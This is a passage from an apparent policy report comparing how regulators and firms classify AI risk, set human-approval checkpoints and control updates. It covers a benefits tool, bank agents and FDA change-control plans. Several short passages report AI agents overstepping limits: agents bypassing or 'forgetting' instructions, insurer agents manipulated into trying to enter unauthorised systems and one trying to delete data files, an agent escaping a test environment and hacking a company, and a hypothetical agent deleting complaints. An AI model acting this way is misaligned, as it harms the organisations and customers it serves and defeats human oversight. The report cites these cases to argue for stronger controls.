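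These articles do not require an officer to approve every stopped payment. The AI Act requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In that case, two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a human on the loop may be enough for the AI Act, although data protection law can require more.

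Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The National Law Review reports that the rules for Annex III uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a second postponement, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This one covers AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market may qualify for a further grace period.

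### The US definition of high-impact AI

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, on their access to services such as housing and credit, or on critical infrastructure and other important assets. Agencies must also presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including deciding whether people remain eligible for ongoing benefits, which closely matches the benefits tool.

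An agency using high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and invite feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

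The memo allows several exceptions. An official can find in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition. The benefits agency, for example, might argue that its officers weigh so much other evidence that the tool is not a principal basis for their decisions. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. That officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and finding where the law allows.

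Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out "when possible". Unlike a silent trial, such a pilot can affect real people. The benefits agency could stop payments to several hundred families in a pilot before it had finished the tests meant to protect those families. Canada's 2024 proposals treat a system as in production once its output affects real clients, even if the department calls it a user test.

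M-25-21 excludes software that follows only rules written by people. If the benefits agency replaced its machine-learning tool with a fixed formula, the memo would no longer cover the system, though a wrong result would harm the recipient just as much. Canada's Directive does cover rules-based systems. It is sensible to include them in an organisation's own inventory too, since the harm from Robodebt came from a simple comparison of incomes.

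### Singapore's sorting of agents' actions

Singapore's framework for AI agents is guidance that organisations can apply as they see fit. It starts with what the agent is used for, but IMDA then advises organisations to set "significant checkpoints" at which an agent needs a person's approval. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above a chosen amount. The May 2026 version also added two risk factors, the system's complexity and whether an outside supplier provides or runs the agent.

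Suppose the benefits agency turns its tool into an agent that reads a recipient's file, compares it with payroll data, drafts a letter, sends it and stops the payment. The agent could probably read and compare records without approval, as long as the agency limits its access to personal data. Sending the letter needs approval because it can't be undone, and so does stopping the payment because the stakes are high. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer write a justification before approving or rejecting, which would slow down an officer who might otherwise decide without checking the case.

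IMDA also advises that systems refuse an action if the approver is unavailable. In this case, refusing keeps payments running. But if the agent renewed payments each month, refusing by default would cut people off, so the agency has to decide which outcome is safe before it sets the default.

Companies set different limits and checks for AI agents. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels, based on factors such as what they can do, what data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top may need a technical design review and further testing. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, but cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept the customer. People check the income and financial documents partway through as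 well as the final memo, so an early misreading is less likely to carry through to the end.

GovTech used similar factors to plan the phased rollout of its coding agents. It began with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the second phase, it is adding users and connections to other software separately, which makes it easier to tell which of the two caused a problem. The first connection is to the design program Figma, and GovTech's developers can use the connections before the rest of government.

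GovTech reports no error rates, so its account does not show that the agents would have caused more harm under a faster rollout.

### The welfare payment under all four methods

| | Canada | EU | US | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the method sorts | Systems, by points | Uses, from a list | Uses, by a definition and a list | Uses, then single actions |
| Result for the benefits tool | Level III at 94 points | High-risk from December 2027 | Presumed high-impact | Approval before it sends a letter or stops a payment |
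| Must a person approve each stopped payment? | Yes at Level III, no at Level II | Not under the AI Act | No, but oversight must suit the use | Recommended |
| Routes to lighter treatment | Mitigation points, unknown answers | Article 6(3), but not for profiling | Written finding, waiver or pilot | The organisation decides |

All four methods treat the tool as a serious risk, but only Canada's can legally require an officer to make each decision, and a strong mitigation score can remove that requirement. An agency that wants a person to approve every stopped payment should therefore write this into its own policy, because a "high-risk" label may not require it.

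The methods differ partly because they use different criteria, although all of them consider severity. Canada includes an explicit question about reversibility and Singapore treats it as a risk factor, but it is not part of the US definition. In the EU, the Commission must consider reversibility before changing the list of high-risk uses, but a provider checking the list for its own system does not weigh it separately. Bank supervisors also consider how much money depends on a model. This is a poor guide for benefits decisions, because a small payment can matter a great deal to the person who loses it.

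The number of people affected gets little weight in these rules. Canada's instructions mention it as a reason to review an assessment more often, and the US definition leaves it out. But the number affects both the total harm and how much time a reviewer can give each case. If the benefits tool checks 200,000 people a month and wrongly recommends stopping 1% of payments, its officers face 2,000 mistakes a month. A tool with the same error rate that checks 200 people a month makes two mistakes, and one careful officer could investigate both.

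The vulnerability of the people affected matters for a similar reason. In the benefits case, someone who is ill or cannot read the letter is less likely to appeal, so an error that could be reversed may never be. Canada's questionnaire asks about effects on disabled people and other disadvantaged groups. Singapore's published factors do not include vulnerability, although the list is open-ended.

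Autonomy is the hardest criterion to use well. Singapore counts it as a factor that makes errors more likely, and the EU exempts some tools that do not materially influence a decision. Both approaches are reasonable, but they let an organisation get a lower risk rating by claiming that a person is in charge. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". This rule is safer for a first sorting, because the organisation has not yet tested whether the oversight works.

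### Dangerous actions inside harmless uses

A use can look harmless when its name describes only the goal and not what the software can do along the way. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance. It does not decide who is eligible, so a list of eligibility decisions would probably miss it. In a significant number of cases, however, the agent put personal details into the application that did not belong there, and such a disclosure cannot be undone once the form is sent. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant, or treated all the information it had as required.

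An AI system's permissions can change its risk even when its use stays the same. An office assistant that schedules meetings can easily move one it got wrong, but if it can also email people outside the organisation, it can make mistakes it cannot undo. An agent that controls a whole computer can do nearly anything its user could do with a browser. A risk assessment made before the assistant had these permissions would not cover the risks they add.

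Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits the actions its payroll agent can take. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. A rule written only in the agent's instructions would be weaker, because agents may bypass or "forget" such instructions, as IMDA warns in its guidance on the agent platform OpenClaw.

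Sorting by action has its own weakness, because someone has to judge how far each action can be undone. Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but cannot take back information that someone has already read. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. One request for a payslip is a small burden, but a benefit recipient who gets six in a month may miss one and lose the benefit. An organisation needs to assess the whole use to notice such cumulative harm, and each action to decide where to put its checkpoints.

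### When human involvement counts as meaningful

The benefits agency also has to follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which sorts decisions by whether a person really took part. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but these still require safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include the rights to obtain human intervention, give one's view and contest the decision.

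An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", so regulators ask whether the human involvement is meaningful. The UK has put this test into law in its own version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, explains that the UK has also relaxed its restrictions on such decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It advises that reviews be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

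Meaningful human involvement has to happen before the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes it from human intervention, which a person can request after a solely automated decision. For example, an officer who is meaningfully involved might catch an error before a family's payment stops, but with intervention alone, the family loses the payment first and then has to ask for a review.

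The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. An officer cannot do this if the only information they see is "income mismatch, stop payment".

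A recommendation can count as a decision. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that produces a credit score makes an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, if officers nearly always follow the benefits tool, the agency may not be able to rely on their signatures as proof that a person made the decision. But a high rate of agreement, like that of the police officers who used VioGén, does not by itself prove that officers are deferring to the tool. The agency needs evidence of how its officers reach their decisions, and seeded cases could provide some of it.

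Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act overlap, but they require different things of the people involved. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* contrasts the GDPR's requirement for meaningful participation with the AI Act's added requirements for overseers' competence, training and authority. An agency could assign well-trained people to watch the benefits tool, as the AI Act requires, but its decisions would still be solely automated under the GDPR if those people took no part in individual cases.

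### Whether organisations classify their systems correctly

These rules reflect official judgement and are not evidence that agencies that follow them harm fewer people. Testing that would require comparing outcomes under different rules, or before and after a rule took effect. The rules also cannot work as intended if organisations put their systems in the wrong risk category.

The clearest evidence of misclassification comes from recruitment. The ICO found that most of the employers it examined thought their automated tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed people were meaningfully involved, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making solely automated decisions in practice. Employers generally said they required hiring managers to review the tools' scores, so a written requirement was evidently not enough. According to Chambers, the regulator spoke to 30 employers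 between March 2025 and January 2026. That sample is too small to estimate how common the mistake is across the economy, and we cannot tell from it whether employers misjudged their systems honestly or preferred the answer that meant less work. In a draft assessment of new guidance, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the test of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

All four methods leave someone with an incentive to under-rate risk. In Canada, the senior official responsible for the program completes the assessment. In the EU, the provider that wants to sell a system decides whether an exception applies. In US agencies, the chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can waive safeguards. Outside review helps, but Canada's Directive requires no expert review at Level I, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the experts who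 might have noticed the error. An organisation can close this gap by having someone independent check a random sample of its low ratings.

Some misclassification comes from rules that are hard to apply. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft when the EU published the Omnibus in July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists reports that agencies struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess risk. If they assess too early, they do not yet know what the product can do, and if they wait until after signing, they may have little power to change it.

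Missing assessments are harder to detect than wrong ones, because there is nothing to review. Canada's public assessments and the EU's register help reveal these gaps only if someone can compare them with a full list of systems in use. US agencies must publish an inventory of most of their AI uses every year, which gives outsiders a starting point. An organisation can do the same check internally by comparing its risk ratings with its software purchases and the permissions it has given to AI agents.

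An organisation can also measure whether its ratings are consistent, which none of the four methods requires. Suppose two teams rate the same 100 uses independently, each marks ten as high-risk, and they agree on 94 of the 100. Two teams that picked their ten at random would agree on about 82 on average, because both would rate most uses low-risk. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is about 0.67 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The disagreements are more useful than this score. Each team rated three uses high-risk that the other rated low, and those six uses deserve a discussion, and the stricter rating until the teams agree.

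Two teams can agree on a rating and both be wrong, especially if they share a manager who wants the project approved. After a year or so, the organisation can compare its ratings with what happened. If recipients win as many appeals per thousand decisions against "low-risk" systems as against "high-risk" ones, and the mistakes harm them as much, the triage is not separating dangerous decisions from safe ones.

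## How banks are told to rate risk and set approval triggers

A single risk rating has to cover both how much an organisation depends on a system and how much harm the system could do. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance for banks, insurers and other financial firms that separates the two. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also covers staged approval, performance thresholds and the points at which an AI agent needs a person's permission.

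The final version followed on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it contains 12 voluntary practices: four on governing AI across the organisation and eight on managing each system from its first assessment onwards. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

### Two ratings for every use

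The procedure starts with an inventory. For each use, the June draft suggests recording the system's purpose, which applications the firm has approved or prohibited, what data and suppliers it relies on, who is accountable and the test results. Some large international banks keep this in dedicated software that tracks approvals and shows which models depend on one another. Some banks with fewer AI uses keep it in a spreadsheet. Either can miss "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without permission.

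Agents need extra entries, such as the tools they can access and the limits on what they may do. Some banks use one agent in several jobs, so they record its known risks and permitted uses separately from any single job. The more experienced banks "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries. This avoids repeated reviews, but the certificate should lapse if, for example, someone lets an agent edit customer files that it could previously only read.

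The firm then rates each use separately for materiality and risk. Materiality is how important the use is to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet its legal duties. Risk is the use's capacity to harm the firm or its customers. According to the FSB, risk depends on factors such as the system's autonomy, its access to other systems and sensitive data, and whether human oversight is feasible.

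Suppose a bank has an agent that corrects customers' addresses and can open and edit all 400,000 customer records. Its materiality is low, because if it stopped working, some letters would arrive late. But one misread instruction could corrupt all the records overnight, and a fraudster who tricked the agent into changing an address could have a replacement card sent there. The agent is therefore high-risk despite its minor task, and a bank that sorted its AI uses only by materiality would give it a light review.

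The FSB also distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. Without safeguards, the address agent could damage 400,000 records. The bank could let it open only records with a pending request, about 300 a day, and edit only the address field. The worst accident in a day would then affect fewer than one customer in a thousand. The fraud risk would remain because the agent could still change addresses, so the bank might require a person to approve any new card requested soon after a change.

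Keeping both risk ratings on file shows how much the bank relies on its safeguards. If a software update removes the restriction on which records the agent can open, staff can check the ratings to see how serious that is. A human reviewer is also a safeguard, so adding one should not lower the inherent rating. It can lower the residual rating, but only as far as the bank has evidence that the review is effective.

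Ratings also go out of date. Firms often start with AI in non-critical work and extend it to critical operations as they gain confidence. The FSB advises them to reassess materiality regularly and whenever they decide to extend AI to critical operations, and to reassess risk regularly and after events such as an incident or a fall in performance. Ratings can also go down, for instance when staff come to understand a complex model better.

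A use can also become critical without anyone deciding this. If loan officers start using the agent's corrected addresses to confirm where applicants live, the agent now supports lending, even though its software hasn't changed. A bank is more likely to notice this if its inventory records who uses each system's output and someone checks that entry periodically.

### Staged approvals and thresholds set in advance

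For riskier or more important uses, the firm can require staged approvals. Staff first experiment under supervision in a controlled environment, then run a pilot, and only then deploy the system. In one of the FSB's examples, a large insurer gives a language model to some of its claims adjusters. Qualified staff check its output before anyone uses it, and none of it goes directly to customers. The insurer will extend the system only after more tests, including whether its answers stay within a certain range.

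In another example, a firm bars an agent from all financial transactions while reviewers try to persuade it to exceed its limits. Such attempts can find serious faults. DIGIT reports that, in a case study from the final version, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A silent trial on ordinary claims might have missed these faults, because few such claims contain an attempt to manipulate the agent.

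The FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see any results, where possible. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a model may see an error rate of 4% and decide that anything under 5% is acceptable. The thresholds should cover every relevant aspect of performance, such as accuracy, stability over time, and how well the system performs under new conditions and with extreme inputs. They separate results that are acceptable from those that need investigation and those that indicate significant problems.

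The bank might test the address agent on 500 past requests to which it knows the right answers. The numbers here are invented, but the responses follow the FSB's suggestions.

| Band | Wrong changes in 500 requests | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0–10 (up to 2%) | Moves to the next stage |
| Investigate | 11–25 (up to 5%) | Tests further and monitors more closely |
| Serious | 26 or more | Updates, redevelops or retires the agent |

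The size of the test matters as much as the thresholds. An agent with a true error rate of 4%, twice the acceptable rate, has only about a 1% chance of making ten errors or fewer in 500 requests, but about a 23% chance of passing a 100-request test with the same 2% limit. An agent with an acceptable true error rate of exactly 2% would land in the middle band of the larger test by chance about 42% of the time, so it makes sense to investigate such a result before rejecting the agent.

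One large international bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business but postponed it after testing and kept its existing model, which did not use AI. The bank had expected the new model to outperform the old one, but in tests it was not consistently better, and stability was one of its weaknesses. Its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, and other parts of its design did not fully fit the conditions in which the bank would run it. It was also more complex and so harder to assess.

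The FSB gives no figures for this case and does not say whether the bank had set its thresholds beforehand. Postponing was relatively easy because the old model still worked. A bank that has already dismissed the staff who did the work has no such fallback, which is a good reason to keep the old process available during a pilot.

Thresholds are harder to set for agents, because testers have to judge the steps as well as the result. The address agent might correct an address properly after opening 40 records it had no reason to open. The FSB calls the assessment of agents a live area of research, but a bank can still set some limits in advance, such as allowing no attempts to open a record without a pending request.

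If results are disappointing, a firm may add human oversight or limit the system to lower-risk work. The FSB says that in many cases these measures should last only until the firm can fix the underlying problem. If they have no end date, reviewers could spend years correcting the same fault.

### When an agent must ask for approval

Once an agent is in use, the firm needs to decide which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval. The June draft suggests approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, which resembles Singapore's sorting of individual actions. For payments above a certain value, it suggests approval by one or two people. A firm can also deny the agent direct access to the payment system, so that a person has to carry out the transaction.

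A bank that limits each payment an agent can make without approval also needs to limit the total per recipient and per hour. If the limit is £10,000 per payment, the agent could settle a £24,000 invoice in three payments of £8,000. At 50 payments an hour, it could send out £500,000 an hour without approval. The bank can base the hourly limit on how long a person would take to notice a fault and how much the bank could afford to lose in that time.

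Banks handle too many card payments for people to approve each one, but people can approve the rules that flag suspicious payments. One large international bank has an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier.

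That comparison cannot separate the agent's contribution from the analysts' or from changes in criminals' behaviour. The FSB also does not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected, or how many bad ones they approved. These reviews matter because a single approval affects many customers. If a bank handles five million payments a day, a rule that wrongly blocks one in a thousand stops 5,000 legitimate payments daily. Analysts can reduce this danger by testing each proposed rule on past payments before approving it.

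The FSB says the people who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed or built it. Developers know where their system tends to fail, but they have a reason to see its failures as minor. An independent monitor can ask them to help diagnose a problem and still decide to suspend the system.

The FSB also suggests setting triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. A bank might start with a human in the loop for every payment an agent makes, and change to a human on the loop after 1,000 payments without an error. The error count is only reliable if someone verifies the payments independently, since the reviewer may have missed some errors.

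Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty about the true error rate. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of cases, so after 1,000 payments with no errors, the rate is probably below about 0.3%. At 200 payments a day, that could still mean three wrong payments in a five-day week. A bank might accept this for £50 refunds but not for house deposits. Restoring full approval should take less evidence, perhaps a single serious error, because a few days of unnecessary reviews usually cost less than a repeat of the mistake.

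The FSB recommends that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and overrides that suggest the agent is badly out of line with what the firm wants. Neither pattern shows by itself whether the agent or the reviewer is at fault. To find out, the firm can ask an experienced person to decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the agent's or the reviewer's answer.

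Reviewers who learn that approving everything prompts an investigation may change a few harmless details to look careful. This is less likely to work on seeded cases, where they have to find the actual error. Rewarding the quality of oversight decisions, as the FSB recommends, would also help, as long as managers do not reward reviewers for clearing the most cases.

### Stronger wording on agents in the final version

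The FSB's June draft listed approval checkpoints as one of several steps that firms could take to oversee agents. In the final version, the FSB more directly tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

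The article also describes wider concern among policymakers about AI systems that get around safeguards. In July 2026, between the draft and the final version, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The payment system or database should therefore enforce the approval trigger itself for the most dangerous actions, much as Terminal 3's hardware enforces its payroll limits.

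The FSB also dropped a draft recommendation that firms adapt their human resources processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, the FSB instead warns in the final version that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

A bank should give each AI agent an identity, limited access and a responsible manager, as it does for each employee. But managers also rely on employees to understand what an instruction leaves out. An agent told to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday may delete them because that empties the queue, whereas a clerk would know not to.

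A good record is also weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how an employee will. An employee who has worked carefully for a year is unlikely to change suddenly, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without giving the bank adequate notice, a problem that the June draft mentions. A bank that gave an agent more freedom because of its record should therefore test the agent again after such a change.

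### US guidance on models and its gap for agents

Banks had rules for checking models long before they had AI agents. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. Both rely on validation, independent challenge and monitoring.

Validating a model that predicts which borrowers will default means testing whether its assumptions and data make sense for the bank's loans. Independent challenge means knowledgeable people who did not build the model question it and have enough influence to get it changed. If the model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, monitoring should reveal the gap, and the challengers should be able to make the developers explain it or limit the model's use.

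Independent reviewers achieve little if they lack influence. SR 11-7 already based good challenge on incentives, competence and influence, which are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for a reviewer. The FSB says that people who test and audit AI should be separate from its developers and have the skill and power to challenge them effectively.

These methods test the model, but a bank that has loan officers review the model's predictions also needs to test the officers. Comparing predicted with actual defaults does not show whether an officer corrects the model's mistakes or adds new ones. To find out, the bank has to record the model's prediction and the officer's decision separately, and compare both with whether the borrower repaid. Even then, it will not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

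SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. It covers the model that predicts defaults, but not an agent that reads the prediction, drafts a refusal and emails it to the customer. Such an agent can do harm even if the prediction is right, for example by sending the refusal to the wrong person.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, addressed this gap on 4 November 2026 by issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new name for AI, following an executive order. A footnote in the framework confirms that the principles in the OCC's model risk bulletin apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative or agentic ones.

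The OCC advises examiners to consider the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has given an agent to act, more than its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This supports the FSB's separation of risk from materiality and suggests that a bank should not exempt an agent from review just because its software is simple.

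The OCC says a bank's risk classification may take the degree of human oversight into account, but the FSB's inherent rating excludes it.

The OCC's framework is more specific in other respects. Its factors for classifying a use include reversibility, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), while the FSB's draft list of risk factors does not mention it separately. The OCC's definition of a human on the loop includes the authority and practical ability to intervene. The number of decisions can help determine how closely people should be involved. Under the framework, monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. This is useful because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time may still make a payment large enough to ruin the bank.

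Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates neither enforceable requirements nor supervisory expectations for banks. It mostly describes what a bank "may" do. A bank could therefore run an agent with none of these controls and not breach the framework, although SI, as the OCC calls it, does not change the bank's existing legal obligations.

### Accountability and the fear of prescription

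The Financial Stability Board (FSB) considers it a common misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight of AI. It also considers real-time human monitoring of AI agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows.

The FSB therefore accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, with people responding to its alerts. This makes larger volumes manageable, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. The FSB notes that comparing two models is most helpful when the second uses different data or methods, and it would be sensible to choose monitors the same way.

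The FSB holds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Accountability can give executives a reason to pay for good controls, though it cannot stop a payment that has already gone out. It is also weaker where customers bear the loss. A bank will quickly notice if a trading model loses £1 million, but may not notice 1,000 wrongly refused loans. To be fair and useful, accountability has to rest with someone who can restrict or switch off the agent, not just with the employee who approved its last action.

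The danger for the industry is that examples become requirements. The FSB presents its practices as a menu and says they are neither an international standard nor a required approach. However, Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expected the draft to influence how supervisors work. If examiners ask every bank whether it follows a particular example, banks will find it hard to treat that example as optional.

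The objection is reasonable because a control that works well at one bank can work badly at another. Suppose supervisors came to expect human approval for every payment above £10,000. A bank whose typical payment is £15,000 would have to review most of its payments, and its reviewers would soon tire. A bank whose typical payment is £200 would review almost nothing, even if its agent were making hundreds of small mistakes a day.

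But almost any arrangement could satisfy guidance that requires only "appropriate" oversight, a weakness Langer and colleagues also found in checklists. Supervisors could avoid both problems by letting each bank choose its limits and asking for evidence that they work. A bank would have to explain how it chose its approval limit and report how many errors fall below it and what share of errors reviewers catch above it.

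In its draft, the FSB asks firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, but it sets no measure for this, and its case studies give more detail on speed. At one regional bank, an AI assistant cut the time to generate a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, leaving fewer than one item in five for someone to correct. The FSB reports that credit approvers rated more than 70% of the assistant's content as valuable reference material, but it does not report how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

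## How medicine, drug manufacturing and aviation stage approval and control changes

Bank supervisors mostly let each bank decide how to approve AI. Makers of medical devices and aircraft usually need a regulator's approval before a system goes into use, and drug manufacturers have to keep evidence ready for inspectors. These industries also have detailed procedures for changing a system after approval, which matters for AI because its makers can retrain or replace it at any time.

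### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get planned changes approved along with the device. The first plans date from 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

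One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms but still detects real emergencies.

The plan begins with a description of modifications. The maker would state what it will retrain and why, how often it expects to update the software, whether updates install automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

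The modification protocol then sets out how, for each change, the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance, install the update, inform users and monitor the result. It also states the acceptance criteria for the performance tests. The maker has to keep test data away from the people who develop the model.

The FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows the new version to detect at most two percentage points fewer. The maker runs both versions on 1,000 recorded emergencies. The old one detects 900 and the new one 895, and they disagree on 45. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so the new version passes this part of the test because even the larger loss is within the two-point limit. With the same rates on only 200 emergencies,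 the interval would have included losses of up to 3.4 points and the new version would have failed. A maker with too little data therefore can't install the update, which is the safer default. The new version must also give significantly fewer false alarms.

The last part is the impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, if the maker also plans to support a new blood pressure sensor and its readings are noisier, they could bring back the false alarms that the retraining removed.

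If a version misses its criteria, the maker must record the failure and not install that version. The maker may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep retesting until a bad version passes by luck. The FDA also expects makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If they compared it only with the latest one, five updates could each lose 1.5 points, stay within a two-point limit and leave the device 7.5 points worse than the one the FDA approved.

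### Which changes need a new application

A maker can install a change without a new application if the plan includes the change and the maker follows the protocol. If the retrained intensive-care software turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application before it can advertise that feature, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can also need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to determine the right answers by a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it must apply again. A company that wanted to give patients a skin-lesion tool meant for doctors would also have to apply again, because patients using it alone face risks that the plan did not consider. Changing the plan itself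 generally needs approval too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions. An organisation could draw a similar flowchart for its own AI, so that the team that wants an update does not decide at the time whether it counts as a big change.

One example is Fibresolve, software that looks for a scarring lung disease in chest scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan allowed the second version to score up to ten percentage points lower than the first on either the share of sick patients detected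 or the share of other patients correctly cleared.

The first version detected 41.0% of the sick patients and the second 44.6%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1 points, well within the limit. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published percentages imply that the second was correct for eight of them. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300, the system uses the first version.

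This is good evidence that the update did little harm, but weaker evidence that it helped. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve, and the 300 patients were the same ones as in the study behind the original authorisation. Both versions also detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, so an update can pass a comparison with its predecessor and still have the same weaknesses.

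The study compared two versions of the software and did not test whether doctors made better diagnoses with the new one. In an appendix, the FDA asks makers to consider whether a given change requires testing with users. A change to a checkpoint often will, because nurses who have learned to ignore a noisy alarm may keep ignoring it after an update makes it reliable.

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The public summaries of just 26 of the 168 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the test data, so a hospital often can't tell from the summary whether a device was tested on people like its own patients.

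### Drug manufacturing: matching the process the AI replaces

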